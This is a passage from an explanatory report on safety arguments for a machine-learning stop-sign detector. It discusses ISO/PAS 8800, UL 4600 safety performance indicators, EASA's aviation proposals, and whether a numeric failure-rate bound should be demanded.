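They think a convincing argument is possible if either the task or the system is well understood. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they do not think current methods can provide one. Burton had already argued that a directly measured failure rate will typically not be enough on its own, and that engineers also need evidence about the network's weaknesses and about measures taken during operation.

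### What standards and regulators ask for

For road vehicles, the most specific document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. It has passages on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument during operation. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to traffic signs. The requirements he restates for the first step don't prescribe an error rate. Developers must justify their safety requirements and tell the designers of the surrounding system if the component meets them only for some inputs.

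The developers must therefore supply the numbers themselves. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and the number of images the vehicle takes of each sign, and derives a requirement that the component detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. This allows 25 times as many misses per image as the limit of 0.002. The lower standard may be justified because the vehicle has many chances to detect each sign, but a component could also meet it while missing one sign in 20 in every frame that shows that sign. The requirement also has no confidence level, so an engineer could claim to have met it with 95 detections in 100 frames.

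His requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that at least 99 per cent of such frames should produce no false detection, but the literal wording would permit false detections in up to 99 per cent of them.

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, connects the safety case to data from operation. As Herd and Heinemann describe it, an argument is valid only if objective data support every claim. Developers attach safety performance indicators to individual claims. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim no longer holds. Some indicators, such as the number of accidents, record harm after it has happened, while others, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give early warning.

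Each term in the combined formula can have its own indicator. For example, if position records show that 0.1 per cent of stop-sign images come from outside Germany, the claim that p_out is at most 0.0005 has failed, even if no vehicle has run a stop sign. The engineer can then recalculate the bound without waiting for an accident.

In aviation, the rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the different branches of aviation. Durand and colleagues report that,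 under EASA's earlier guidance, applicants need both an estimate of the failure probability and other evidence about the model's performance. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires that inputs in operation match the distribution identified during development. Their report is not binding, but the same conclusion follows from the formula, since p_test applies only to inputs from the ODD.

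### Whether to demand a number

The best practical reason to calculate the bound is that it shows where further work would help. For a component exactly at its limit, counted misses contribute about 0.00105 to the bound, label errors 0.0007 and out-of-scope images 0.00025. Halving the label error rate would lower the bound by 0.00035, which is more than a perfect out-of-scope check could achieve. Without the calculation, a manufacturer might well buy a better out-of-scope check instead. A number also allows a fairer comparison with the alternatives. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* warns that excessive pessimism can block useful technology, just as excessive optimism can lead to disasters, and recommends quantitative assessment to weigh benefits against risks.

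The main objection is that precise arithmetic can hide a weak judgement. Suppose the upper bound on counted misses is 0.0016. The component then fails if p_out is 0.0005 but passes if it is 0.0002. No test inside the ODD can show which value is right, and a team with a release deadline has a motive to prefer the lower one. Requiring engineers to set these estimates before they see the test results would help, as it does for the sample size, but the estimates could still be too optimistic.

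Some harms are also hard to fit into a calculation of probability times severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers an AI system that might cause an existential catastrophe. The severity appears infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. The paper suggests using the ALARP principle to avoid this problem. But ALARP also weighs cost against benefit, and if the harm were truly infinite, no finite cost of preventing it would be disproportionate. The stop-sign example avoids the problem because engineers can give a collision a finite severity and a tolerable rate.

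The manufacturer need not base its decision on the bound alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds that trigger additional safety measures instead of an outright ban. If the combined bound for the stop-sign component were 0.0021, the manufacturer could restrict the vehicle to low-speed roads, where a missed sign is less likely to cause a severe collision, while annotators recheck the labels. It would also have to recalculate the limit for those roads, because the vehicle may encounter more stop signs there.
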